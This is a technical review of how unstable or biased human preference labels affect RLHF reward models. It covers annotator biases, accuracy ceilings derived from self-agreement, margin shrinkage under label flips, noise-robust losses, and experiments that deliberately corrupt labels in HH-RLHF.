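A label on the screen can reverse an annotator's preference. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement into an AI answer at one of four places: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared the placements in random order, both with the ad unmarked and with it marked "Sponsored". The 258 conversations produced 1,548 comparisons with the label and 1,548 without it.

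The researchers fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that gives each of the four placements a score, with the scores adding up to 1. For unmarked ads, the late position scored 0.352 and the end scored 0.281. For marked ads, the late position fell to 0.252 and the end rose to 0.364. Leaving out ties and any order effect, the late position would beat the end 56% of the time without the label and 41% of the time with it. This may not be a nuisance effect, because the label is relevant information and people could reasonably want an openly marked ad kept out of the answer.

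Ai and colleagues also report a reliability of about 0.97 for these scores, which they calculated by splitting the conversations into random halves and comparing the scores from each half. The average ranking of the four positions was therefore very stable across conversations. The figure doesn't measure self-agreement, because individual annotators might often change their answers even when the average ranking is stable.

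Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the question put to annotators in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The annotators compared a vehicle's routes across a grid, not AI responses, and all of them first learned how the vehicle earned and lost points. A vehicle that makes a detour for a coin can be ahead on points despite making worse decisions, so which route is better depends on whether people judge the points or the decisions.

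Three groups of nine people each answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes made choices follow the points slightly more closely, a statistically significant effect. The question about decision-making shifted choices in the intended direction, but not significantly. The significance test treats each choice as a separate data point, so it overstates the evidence from nine people per group. When the researchers added an element of chance to the routes, with ten people per group, neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction.

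Changing the display had a clearer effect. There were three groups of 39 to 43 people. One saw each route's points on the screen, another saw a measure of how far the route's decisions fell short of the best ones, and the third saw neither. People's choices moved toward whichever number they saw (p < 0.01), although nobody told them to use it. Training ten people to judge by one of these numbers also worked, but only the training based on points carried over to an unfamiliar game.

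Wu cites this work as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift annotators' preferences in RLHF. The work supports that claim for routes with a known scoring system, where showing people a number comes close to giving them the answer, but a chatbot's poem has no such number. The reworded questions also asked for different things, so someone who answers them differently isn't being inconsistent. A better test of whether irrelevant wording matters would change the words but keep the meaning. The small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues did this only for harm ratings, not choices.

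### Time pressure and length of session

None of these experiments gave annotators a deadline. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recorded the quickest judgments, using a tool that offers programmers two AI completions of their code and logs which one they accept. The median programmer took 7 seconds to choose, while readers in the audio and text experiment spent an average of 79 seconds on each pair. The tasks are very different, so the gap doesn't show how hurrying affects choices.

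In *Copilot Arena*, programmers were less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer. Waiting therefore affects which comparisons enter the dataset, even if it never changes which completion wins.

The evidence on session length comes from Broukhim and colleagues. At their average speeds, readers took about 26 minutes to get through 20 pairs and listeners took about 45. People worked faster as they went on, especially the readers, but their average ratings stayed the same. The researchers conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable.

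An annotator who gets tired and starts guessing could still give the same ratings on average, so a steady average doesn't show that individual choices are steady. In a follow-up experiment with 22 listeners, reliability for a single annotator fell to 0.03, which Broukhim and colleagues traced to inattentive people who barely distinguished between the responses. Without the faster half of the group, the typical rating gap behind a choice returned to its usual size. But the listeners set their own pace, so the result doesn't show that speed made anyone careless. Careless annotators may have chosen to work fast.

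### Distress

Annotators may also judge differently when their work upsets them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress makes people prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation over ones that move on to advice.

They argue that collecting more labels would not remove such a bias. If a fraction f of the labels come from distressed annotators, and distress raises the chance of choosing the more validating response by δ, that response's overall share rises by f × δ, however large the dataset is. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which is a score difference of 0.12 in a Bradley–Terry model. Training the language model toward higher scores can then make validating responses more common.

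Shared working conditions cause a separate problem by making annotators' judgments correlated. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

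A test-retest study could easily miss the effect of an annotator's distress. Suppose an annotator picks the validating response 50% of the time when calm and 65% of the time when distressed. If each choice is independent, a calm answer and a distressed answer will match half the time, as two calm answers would. Researchers would have to compare which responses people chose in each state, not just how often the answers matched.

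The proposal contains no data from annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw mainly on reports about content moderators, who work under similar arrangements and see disturbing material. They acknowledge that direct evidence about people who compare AI responses is limited. The most direct of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for validation grows with exposure to upsetting content. Testing it requires companies' private records.

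The researchers also plan a pilot study to measure the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an open AI model, on 200 prompts. The pilot would not involve annotators' judgments, and GPT-4o, another AI model, supplied preference ratings used to train Tulu 3. The pilot could show that the researchers can measure the style reliably, but not that annotators' distress causes it. They suggest that later experiments, which would need ethical review, could compare annotators under neutral and stressful conditions.

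### Tested and assumed

Developers sometimes control a nuisance variable without knowing whether it matters. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI-written programs, waits until both results are ready before showing either, because users "might inadvertently prefer faster responses". *Copilot Arena* also waits for both completions, and it randomizes which one appears on top. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure the biases they guard against. *Copilot Arena* does record the position of each completion, so researchers could use its data to estimate a position effect.

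| Condition | Status for people judging AI responses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or listening | Tested | Same winner on 53 of 100 prompts |
| Order of two responses | Tested with ratings | Second response about 2.6 points higher |
| Rating or choosing | Tested on the same people | 60% of answers match |
| "Sponsored" label | Tested, but may be a valid reason to change | Preferred position moves from late to the end |
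| Length of session | Tested for 20 pairs, with ratings | No change in the average |
| Wording of the question | Tested only on vehicle routes | Small effect, significant for one question of two |
| Scores on the screen | Tested only on vehicle routes | Choices follow the displayed score |
| Speed at which responses arrive | Assumed to affect which response wins | Platforms show both at once |
| Time pressure | Assumed | No experiment with a deadline |
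| Distress | Assumed | A hypothesis and a plan for an audit |

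## What the mathematics says about unstable labels

The damage unstable answers do depends on the kind of instability. Simple probability can separate the kinds, and it also shows that we can learn little from a self-agreement figure alone.

### From self-agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose an annotator picks response A with probability p every time a pair comes up, and each attempt is independent of the last. Both answers will be A with probability p², and both will be B with probability (1 − p)², so

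$$\text{self-agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The ten people who repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also gave the same answer 68% of the time.

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach when we score it against single answers like these. A model can't predict which response the annotator will pick on a given day, so it does best by always choosing the one the annotator picks more often. At p = 0.8, that choice is right 80% of the time.

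As shown in the discussion of kappa, an annotator who is certain about 36% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest also has a self-agreement of 68%. The best possible model would match all of the certain labels and half of the random ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 68% on average.

Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, used the general rule for two-way choices to judge how well models could predict people's answers in a visual task. With self-agreement s,

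$$s \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

Let m be the probability of the more frequent answer on one pair, and let s be self-agreement on that pair. The difference m − s equals (1 − m)(2m − 1), which is never negative, so the average of s is the lower limit on the average of m. The difference is zero only when the answer is always the same or is a coin flip. Solving the self-agreement formula for m gives the upper limit, which applies when all pairs are equally difficult. The curve of m against s flattens as s rises, so mixing easy and hard pairs always lowers the average of m for a given average of s.

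The same limits apply when the two answers come from different people, if p is the share of people who choose A. In that case, they apply to a model that has to predict a randomly chosen annotator's answer.

| Judgments | Agreement | Lowest ceiling | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator, AI responses (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Same annotator, only pairs first called "much better" | 73.9% | 73.9% | 84.6% |
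| Same person, lotteries over several days (Spicer and colleagues) | 76.0% | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| Different annotators, InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| Different annotators, Anthropic's pairs (Wu) | 56.1% | 56.1% | 67.5% |

Sampling error widens these ranges. The 68.0% has an interval of 57% to 79%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 57% to 88%. The reward model in the same study, which predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, could be almost at its ceiling or about 12 points below it.

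Agreement between people is usually the more relevant figure for an ordinary reward model, which doesn't take the judge's identity as an input. On the contested kidney pairs, a person's own answers matched about 80% of the time, so a model fitted to that person could predict at best between 80% and 89% of their answers. Two different people's answers matched at most 60% of the time, so a single model for everyone could predict no more than about 72% of answers on any of those pairs, however consistent each person was.

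### Ties on the retest

These formulas assume that annotators have two options, but some of the mismatches in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may be switches to "about the same". Suppose 13 of the 75 second answers were ties, close to the 18% rate in the main study. Of the other 62, 51 would have matched the original choice and 11 would have reversed it. Self-agreement among answers that chose a side would then be 82%, and the ceiling would be between 82% and 90% instead of between 68% and 80%. The study doesn't report how many of the 24 mismatches were ties, so we can't tell how often annotators reversed their choices.

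### When extra votes help

Developers can ask for three answers on each pair and keep the majority. If each answer has an 80% chance of favoring the preferred response, all three favor it 51.2% of the time and exactly two favor it 38.4% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, and five answers would raise this to 94%.

If 64% of pairs are coin flips, the majority of three answers is still a coin flip on those pairs, and a single answer was already right on the rest. Tripling the labeling budget would then achieve nothing, even though self-agreement is 68% in both cases.

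It would help to know which case applies before spending the money, but a third showing of each pair can't settle it. All three answers match 52% of the time in either case, because this probability depends only on the average of p(1 − p), which the self-agreement figure fixes. With four showings, the answers split two against two on 15% of pairs if every pair is an 80–20 choice, and on 24% if the annotator is either certain or guessing. A study would need about 150 pairs, or 600 answers, to have an 80% chance of telling these cases apart at the usual significance threshold. No retest of AI comparisons has come close to that.

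### Averaging over annotators

The formula that linked one annotator's reliability to the average of nine in Broukhim and colleagues' study of ratings is called the Spearman–Brown formula. It works because averaging k independent ratings divides the error by k and leaves the real differences between responses alone. It can also be turned around to find the reliability of one annotator, R₁, from the reliability of the average, R_k:

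$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k}$$

A reliability of 0.80 for a panel of nine annotators implies a reliability of 0.80 / (9 − 6.4), or about 0.31, for a single annotator. A high published figure for a panel is therefore weak evidence that a dataset with one label per pair is reliable.

Low reliability also limits how well a model can appear to perform. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe street images looked. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, and images had 7.4 ratings on average, which gives the averaged ratings a reliability of about 0.54. Even a perfect model would correlate with these averages at only √0.54, or 0.74. The paper's model had a correlation of 0.26, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its poor result.

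Collecting one rating from each of nine people measures general quality more reliably than collecting nine ratings from one person. Suppose 31% of the variance in ratings reflects quality as people in general see it, 39% reflects each person's lasting tastes, and 30% is momentary error. Averaging over nine people reduces the variance from both tastes and error, so reliability as a measure of general quality reaches 0.80. Averaging nine ratings from one person reduces only the momentary error, so reliability is 0.42.

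The 39% and 30% are invented, because a study that asks each person once can't estimate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter makes the same point about AI models taking tests: researchers need repeated attempts at a question to tell an unusual strength on it from a lucky guess. But repetition doesn't expose a bias that all annotators share. If everyone favors the left-hand response and the layout never changes, the formula counts that preference as a real difference between responses.

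### Published ceilings

Few researchers have published accuracy ceilings for models that predict paired choices. The published ceilings are based on several people each judging a pair once, and they depend heavily on the method of calculation.

*TASTE* (2026) had five annotators compare each pair of AI-generated graphic designs. It proposes a ceiling of 0.741 on model accuracy, which is the average share of annotators who voted with the majority. However, each annotator's vote helps to decide the majority, so five people guessing at random would score 0.69, and 0.741 reflects less agreement than it appears to. A second ceiling, 0.767, assumes a model that is always right when at least four annotators agree and guesses when they split three to two.

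If both ceilings describe the same pairs, they imply that annotators were unanimous on about 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36% and split three to two on 47%. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree about 58% of the time. Five votes per pair are enough to compare the two explanations for such a figure:

| Explanation | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair is a 69–31 choice | 16% | 39% | 45% |
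| 15% of pairs are certain, the rest coin flips | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| Implied by *TASTE*'s two ceilings | 17% | 36% | 47% |

The choices between designs look much more like mild preferences than a mixture of certainty and guessing. That casts doubt on the paper's recommendation to treat any accuracy above 0.78 as a probable sign that test data leaked into training. If every pair were a 69–31 choice, a model that always named the more popular design would match the majority of five votes about 83% of the time.

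More votes seem not to help in one example from recorded speech. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) gives ceilings of 0.887, 0.836 and 0.764 for three sets of paired clips, based on how many listeners sided with the majority on pairs that had a clear majority. For the last set, which came from commercial speech systems, the researchers also randomly split each pair's fifteen listeners into two groups, whose majorities agreed only 53% of the time.

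That is almost what coin flips would produce, and it casts doubt on the 0.764. When fifteen people guess, the majority averages about 60% of the votes, and keeping only the pairs with a clear majority raises that figure. The split-group test avoids this problem because one group's votes can't affect the other's majority.

The choice of statistical estimator can matter just as much. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels rather than comparisons, the results for one dataset imply a lowest possible error of about 15% with one estimator and about 39% with another. A claim that a reward model has reached the human ceiling therefore means little without the estimation method and the number of votes per pair.

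### Random flips shrink margins

An annotator who has a clear preference may still click the wrong button. Let e be the flip rate, the share of labels whose direction is reversed, and let P be the probability that the annotator means to choose A. The dataset records A when the annotator means A and doesn't slip, or means B and does:

$$P_{\text{recorded}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reward-model training is a form of logistic regression on score differences. The margin learned for a pair is therefore the logarithm of the recorded odds. At a true margin of 2, the probability P that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 0.881. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped (e = 0.1), the recorded probability falls to 0.805, and the learned margin is ln(0.805/0.195), or 1.42.

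| True margin | e = 0.05 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| No limit | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Large margins shrink the most, so a slightly better response and a vastly better one end up with learned rewards that are too close together. With e = 0.1, doubling the true margin from 2 to 4 raises the learned margin by less than half. The learned margin can't exceed 2.20, because one label in ten is flipped however large the true margin is.

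Unstable labels don't reverse the order of two responses that annotators compare directly, because the recorded probability is above 50% whenever P is above 50% and e is below 50%. But they can change the order of responses that are never compared directly. Suppose four responses have true scores of A = 4, D = 3, B = 1.5 and C = 0, and annotators compare A with C, B with C, and D with B. With e = 0.1, the margin of 4 between A and C shrinks to 2.05. The margins of 1.5 between B and C and between D and B each shrink to 1.12, which puts D 2.24 above C. D now ranks above A, and collecting more labels for the same three pairs won't correct the order.

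Flips also make each label less informative. When two responses are nearly equal, flips multiply the labels' lean toward the better one by 1 − 2e, so detecting that lean takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and more than 6 times as many at e = 0.3. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor for the average update in a method that trains a system directly on comparisons. The noise in each label does not decrease.

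Two sets of experiments are consistent with this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to see the trend clearly when labels are noisy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained real reward models and found that random label noise lowered benchmark scores gradually.

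Whether random error shrinks large margins more than small ones depends on whether annotators still make mistakes when one response is much better. Sun and colleagues simulated errors that were more likely when two responses had similar scores, with the probability of a correct label equal to σ(β × margin). The log-odds of a correct label are then β times the true margin, so every margin shrinks by the same factor and the scores keep their proportions.

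### Correcting for flips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that they do. Their annotators compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and usually answered within 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers' model included a 10% chance that the annotator responded at random. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

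The allowance makes training less sensitive to surprising labels. Suppose the reward model favors A by a margin of 5 and the annotator picks B. Under the standard loss, the gradient of this label's loss with respect to the margin is close to its maximum size. With the allowance, it is about a tenth as large, because a slip by the annotator is a more likely explanation than a bad score. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues didn't say how they chose 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead.

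Another approach is to correct the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If ℓ is the loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e}$$

Suppose each label is flipped with probability e, and let ℓ be the loss on the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss on the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss ((1 − e)ℓ − eℓ′)/(1 − 2e) equals the loss on the true label. The correction removes the bias but adds noise. The corrected loss is 1.125ℓ − 0.125ℓ′ at e = 0.1 and 3ℓ − 2ℓ′ at e = 0.4, where the larger coefficients magnify chance variation in the data.

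A third option, which doesn't require knowing the flip rate, is to use a loss function for which the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite always add up to the same constant. Random flips then multiply the average loss by 1 − 2e and add a constant, so the same model still has the lowest average loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses this property to show that random flips preserve the correct ranking at any flip rate below 50%. The usual reward-model loss doesn't have this property.

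#### Finding the flip rate

Corrections that use e need a good estimate of it, and a retest doesn't provide one. An annotator who picks A 80% of the time may have a true margin of 1.39 and never slip, or a true margin of 1.95 and slip 10% of the time. Self-agreement is 68% either way. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) study feedback on single responses. They note that error rates differ from item to item and generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone, so they estimate the rates using a small set of clean labels, which could come from expert checks or repeated annotation. But when the true preference is evenly split, there is no correct label for an expert to supply.

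Very easy pairs help in estimating the flip rate, because almost any disagreement on them must be a slip. People in the kidney study gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on each easy pair. With a constant flip rate of 5%, that figure would have been at most about 95%, so the rate was probably no higher than 1% for those carefully screened participants. Annotators who judge video clips in a few seconds may well slip more often.

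Automatic estimates are harder to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of labels in public datasets that software flagged as potentially wrong: 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were random flips, no model could predict more than 52.2% of them, and no learned margin could exceed 0.09. The flagged labels probably include many close calls and minority opinions, which a correction for random flips would treat as mistakes.

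### A position habit

Suppose response A has a true margin of 1 over B, and the annotator's habit of favoring the first response adds 1 to that response's margin. When A comes first, its margin is 2 and the annotator picks it 88.1% of the time. When A comes second, the two effects cancel and the annotator picks it 50% of the time. If both orders are equally common, A wins 69.0% of comparisons, which corresponds to a margin of 0.80 instead of 1.

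Balancing the order in which responses are shown keeps position bias from favoring either response, but it makes the preference look weaker than it is. Davidson and Beaver's position term recovers the true margin. In this example, the log-odds are 2 in one order and 0 in the other, so the true margin is their average, 1.

The habit has a surprising effect on retests:

| Retest | Self-agreement |
|---|---|
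| Same order both times | 64.5% |
| Order chosen at random each time | 57.3% |
| Order reversed the second time | 50.0% |
| Annotator with no position habit, any order | 60.7% |

The 64.5% is the average of 79.0% for pairs with A first and 50% for pairs with A second. An annotator with the habit looks more consistent than one without it when the retest keeps the same order, but appears to be guessing when the retest reverses it. The difference in agreement between the two kinds of retest therefore measures the habit. If *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept each response on the same side in both sessions, part of its 68.0% could reflect position.

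The damage is worse if the order isn't balanced. Always showing A first would give it an apparent margin of 2. If one AI model's responses usually appear first, the reward model can learn to favor that model's style, because the text shows style but not position.

### Errors that follow a feature

Annotators' errors can teach a reward model a false preference when they depend on a feature of the response, such as its length. Suppose annotators judge 80% of pairs on quality and simply pick the longer response on the other 20%. When two responses are equally good, annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2), and the reward model learns a margin of 0.41 in its favor. If they guessed at random on that 20% instead, just as many judgments would be careless, but the margin would be zero.

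More data makes the false conclusion that longer responses are better look more certain. With 100 comparisons, labelers would typically choose the longer response between 50% and 70% of the time. With 10,000, the range would narrow to between 59% and 61%, and the reward model could assign high confidence to that conclusion.

In Bradley–Terry terms, a habit of this kind adds a term to the margin:

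$$\text{apparent margin} = (r_A - r_B) + \lambda\,(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B)$$

Here λ is the strength of the habit. The labels depend only on the combined margin, so training can identify that margin but can't divide it into quality and length. *A-IPO* (2025) shows this for another added term, which measures how closely a response matches the user's intent.

Repeating the comparisons doesn't correct an annotator's habit of favoring longer responses. Suppose a short response is better than a long one by 0.6 points, but the long one has 200 more words and the habit adds 1 point per 100 words to its score. The long response then appears better by 1.4 points, so the annotator picks it 80% of the time and gives the same answer on a repeat 68% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers raises the rate of choosing the worse response from 80% to 90%.

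Some people prefer longer answers, and for them λ is part of the preference, not an error. To find out which it is, developers need information from outside the comparisons, such as pairs in which the longer response only adds padding to the shorter one.

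## Training reward models on deliberately corrupted labels

The formulas above assume unlimited data and a reward model that fits it perfectly. Researchers test how unstable labels affect real reward models by reversing a known share of the labels in an existing dataset, training a reward model on the result and comparing it with one trained on the original labels. If they randomly pick which labels to reverse, the reversals are the only systematic difference between the two models.

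### Flipped labels and random labels

Some researchers flip labels and others replace them with random ones, so their percentages of corrupted labels aren't directly comparable. A random label matches the original half the time, so randomizing 20% of labels reverses only about 10% of all labels.

Flipping labels and randomizing them also differ at the extremes. Randomizing every label removes all of the information, as does flipping 50% of them at random, because each label is then as likely to be reversed as not. Flipping every label preserves the information but reverses it, so the reward model would learn to prefer the worse response just as confidently.

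### What happened to margins and accuracy

Wu ran the most detailed of these experiments on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. At each rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) three times.

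The average margin between the chosen and rejected test responses fell to half its original size at a flip rate of 16.3% for the small network and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy on the test pairs fell much more slowly. These are the results for the small network:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Test pairs where the choice differs from the clean model's | Correlation between length and score |
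|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | not given | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

Accuracy reached chance level at 50% flips, which implies that the clean model predicted about 67% of the test labels.

Wu presents the gap between margins and accuracy as a weakness of using accuracy as a quality check. The gap is also mathematically expected, because randomly flipping labels shrinks the margins but usually leaves the same response ahead, and accuracy measures only which response is ahead.

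Errors in the test labels also make the measured loss in accuracy smaller than the true loss. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 15% of test labels wrong, the 4.5 points lost with 30% of training labels flipped would be a true loss of about 6.4 points.

The two halving points are approximate. Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% comes from a curve fitted across that gap. It is also higher than the Bradley–Terry formula allows for a reward model that fits its labels perfectly. Such a model's average margin halves by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and sooner if the margins are large. The larger network may have exceeded this limit because it did not fully fit the labels in its single pass through the data. Wu suggests that larger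 models may tolerate more corruption, but these two networks also differ in design and training settings.

A smaller margin can be harmless. Halving every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and developers could offset it in reinforcement learning by halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Changes in the ranking matter more. With 10% of labels flipped, the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. However, Wu doesn't report how often two clean models rank pairs differently when they start from different random settings, so some of the 11.3% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

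When Wu compared individual models trained on corrupted labels with clean ones, a statistical test detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped and in every comparison when 20% were. But a developer who has only the corrupted dataset has no clean model for comparison. Wu gives the real example of a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of ratings by an AI model. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

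### Drift toward length

As the flip rate rose to 30%, the correlation between the small network's scores and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. This may be because a network can learn to detect length from poor labels but needs better ones to learn subtler qualities.

The larger increase described in Wu's main text, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50% flips, compares two different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores and length follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order. The Pearson correlation at 50% flips was 0.15, about the same as with clean labels.

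A reward model can't learn a preference for length from labels that are wrong half the time. Any link between length and score in the model trained with 50% flips must come from the network's earlier training, from how such networks learn, or from chance. That link may also explain why this model disagreed with the clean model on 43.7% of pairs instead of 50%, since the clean model's scores also rose somewhat with length.

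### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to use a reward model without further training. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best from groups of 1 to 64. The clean reward model then scored the picks.

Using the clean model to pick responses raised its score for the selected response by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate increased and was effectively zero at 50% flips, where picking the highest-scoring response was no better than picking at random.

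The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with N, the number of candidates, even with half the labels flipped. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. The same rise would occur with any scoring rule, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score. If the scores were random numbers from a bell curve, the highest of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Rising scores are therefore not evidence that the responses are improving, and developers need an independent judge to measure that.

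The judge in this test was not fully independent. If the same copy of the clean model both picked and judged the responses, its gain was guaranteed by the same arithmetic. The clean model had also learned from noisy human labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are wrong.

A simple calculation from the 63% agreement gives a higher error rate, about 24%. It assumes that every pair has a right answer and that researchers and annotators each get it wrong independently at the same rate e, so they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes, though, so neither figure is a reliable error rate.

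Wu's flips come on top of these existing errors, but the two rates don't add up because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If 15% of the original labels are wrong and Wu flips 10% at random, 22% are wrong afterward. The experiment shows how far added flips move a reward model from one trained on the original labels, but not how far either model is from what people want, because no one judged the selected responses. Wu also acknowledges that Best-of-N is only a stand-in for full reinforcement learning.

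### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also selected labels to flip by margin, flipping the 30% of training pairs with the largest margins in one condition and the 30% with the smallest in another. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both networks, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. The small network's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. If this is right, inconsistency in human labels is especially harmful, because people change their answers most often on close calls.

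Simple theory predicts the opposite. Suppose a dataset has ten pairs: three close ones with a true margin of 0.2, four with a margin of 1 and three clear ones with a margin of 2.5. Flipping the close labels changes little, because they were almost evenly split to begin with:

| Labels flipped | Labels that favor the better response |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| The three close pairs | 70.5% |
| The three clear pairs | 48.0% |

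Wu is partly right that close calls have a disproportionate influence on what the reward model learns. Once a model has learned the margins, a correct label pushes the margin of a close pair with a force of 0.45, compared with 0.08 for a clear pair. A flipped label pushes the margin in the wrong direction, with a force of 0.55 for the close pair and 0.92 for the clear one, so flipping changes the push by exactly 1 in both cases. Clear pairs usually differ more in the qualities that the reward model scores, so the same change should do more damage there.

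An earlier experiment also casts doubt on Wu's argument. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used comparisons of summaries that several annotators, sometimes as many as 22, had judged. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, using the pairs with the highest agreement between annotators, the pairs with the lowest, pairs with a range of agreement, and a random set. The model trained on low-agreement pairs learned most slowly and was clearly the least accurate on 1,267 test comparisons. If close calls drove learning, it should have done well. Close calls may still help, because the model trained on a range of agreement beat the one trained only on high agreement.

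Wu defines the margin for test pairs as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, but doesn't state which model scored the training pairs or whether they were sorted by signed or absolute margin. If Wu used absolute margins, the lowest-margin pairs are close calls, and the example above applies. If Wu used signed margins, the lowest-margin pairs are mostly ones where the model scored the rejected response higher. A model with 67% accuracy does this for about a third of pairs, enough to fill the whole bottom 30%. Flipping those labels would make them match the model's scores, which should strengthen the signal.

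Neither definition explains the result. Accidentally reversing the sorting order would produce roughly the reported pattern, but so might some property of the networks that the simple theory leaves out. The experiment needs to be repeated with a clearly stated definition before anyone relies on the finding.

### Other experiments with noisy labels

Concern about noisy labels predates these experiments. Wu cites Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) for the finding that reward models seem robust to random flips at rates below 30% to 40%. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) cite Gao and colleagues (2024) on noisy and subjective annotations, and argue that this noise, together with networks' tendency to learn shortcuts, produces reward models that language models can exploit. They also describe an earlier remedy, combining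 several reward models, which Coste and colleagues studied, among others. This improves robustness, but developers must train and maintain every model.

#### Labels with a strength

*Beyond Binary Preferences* studied labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers a response. Its reward model learns from a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better" with a tie in the middle, and it learns for itself how large a margin each point represents. The researchers replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human comparisons, with random points on the scale. A random point falls on the opposite side from the original preference three times in seven, so the share of reversed labels is lower than the share of random ones. The researchers then tested the models on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench:

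| Labels randomized | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

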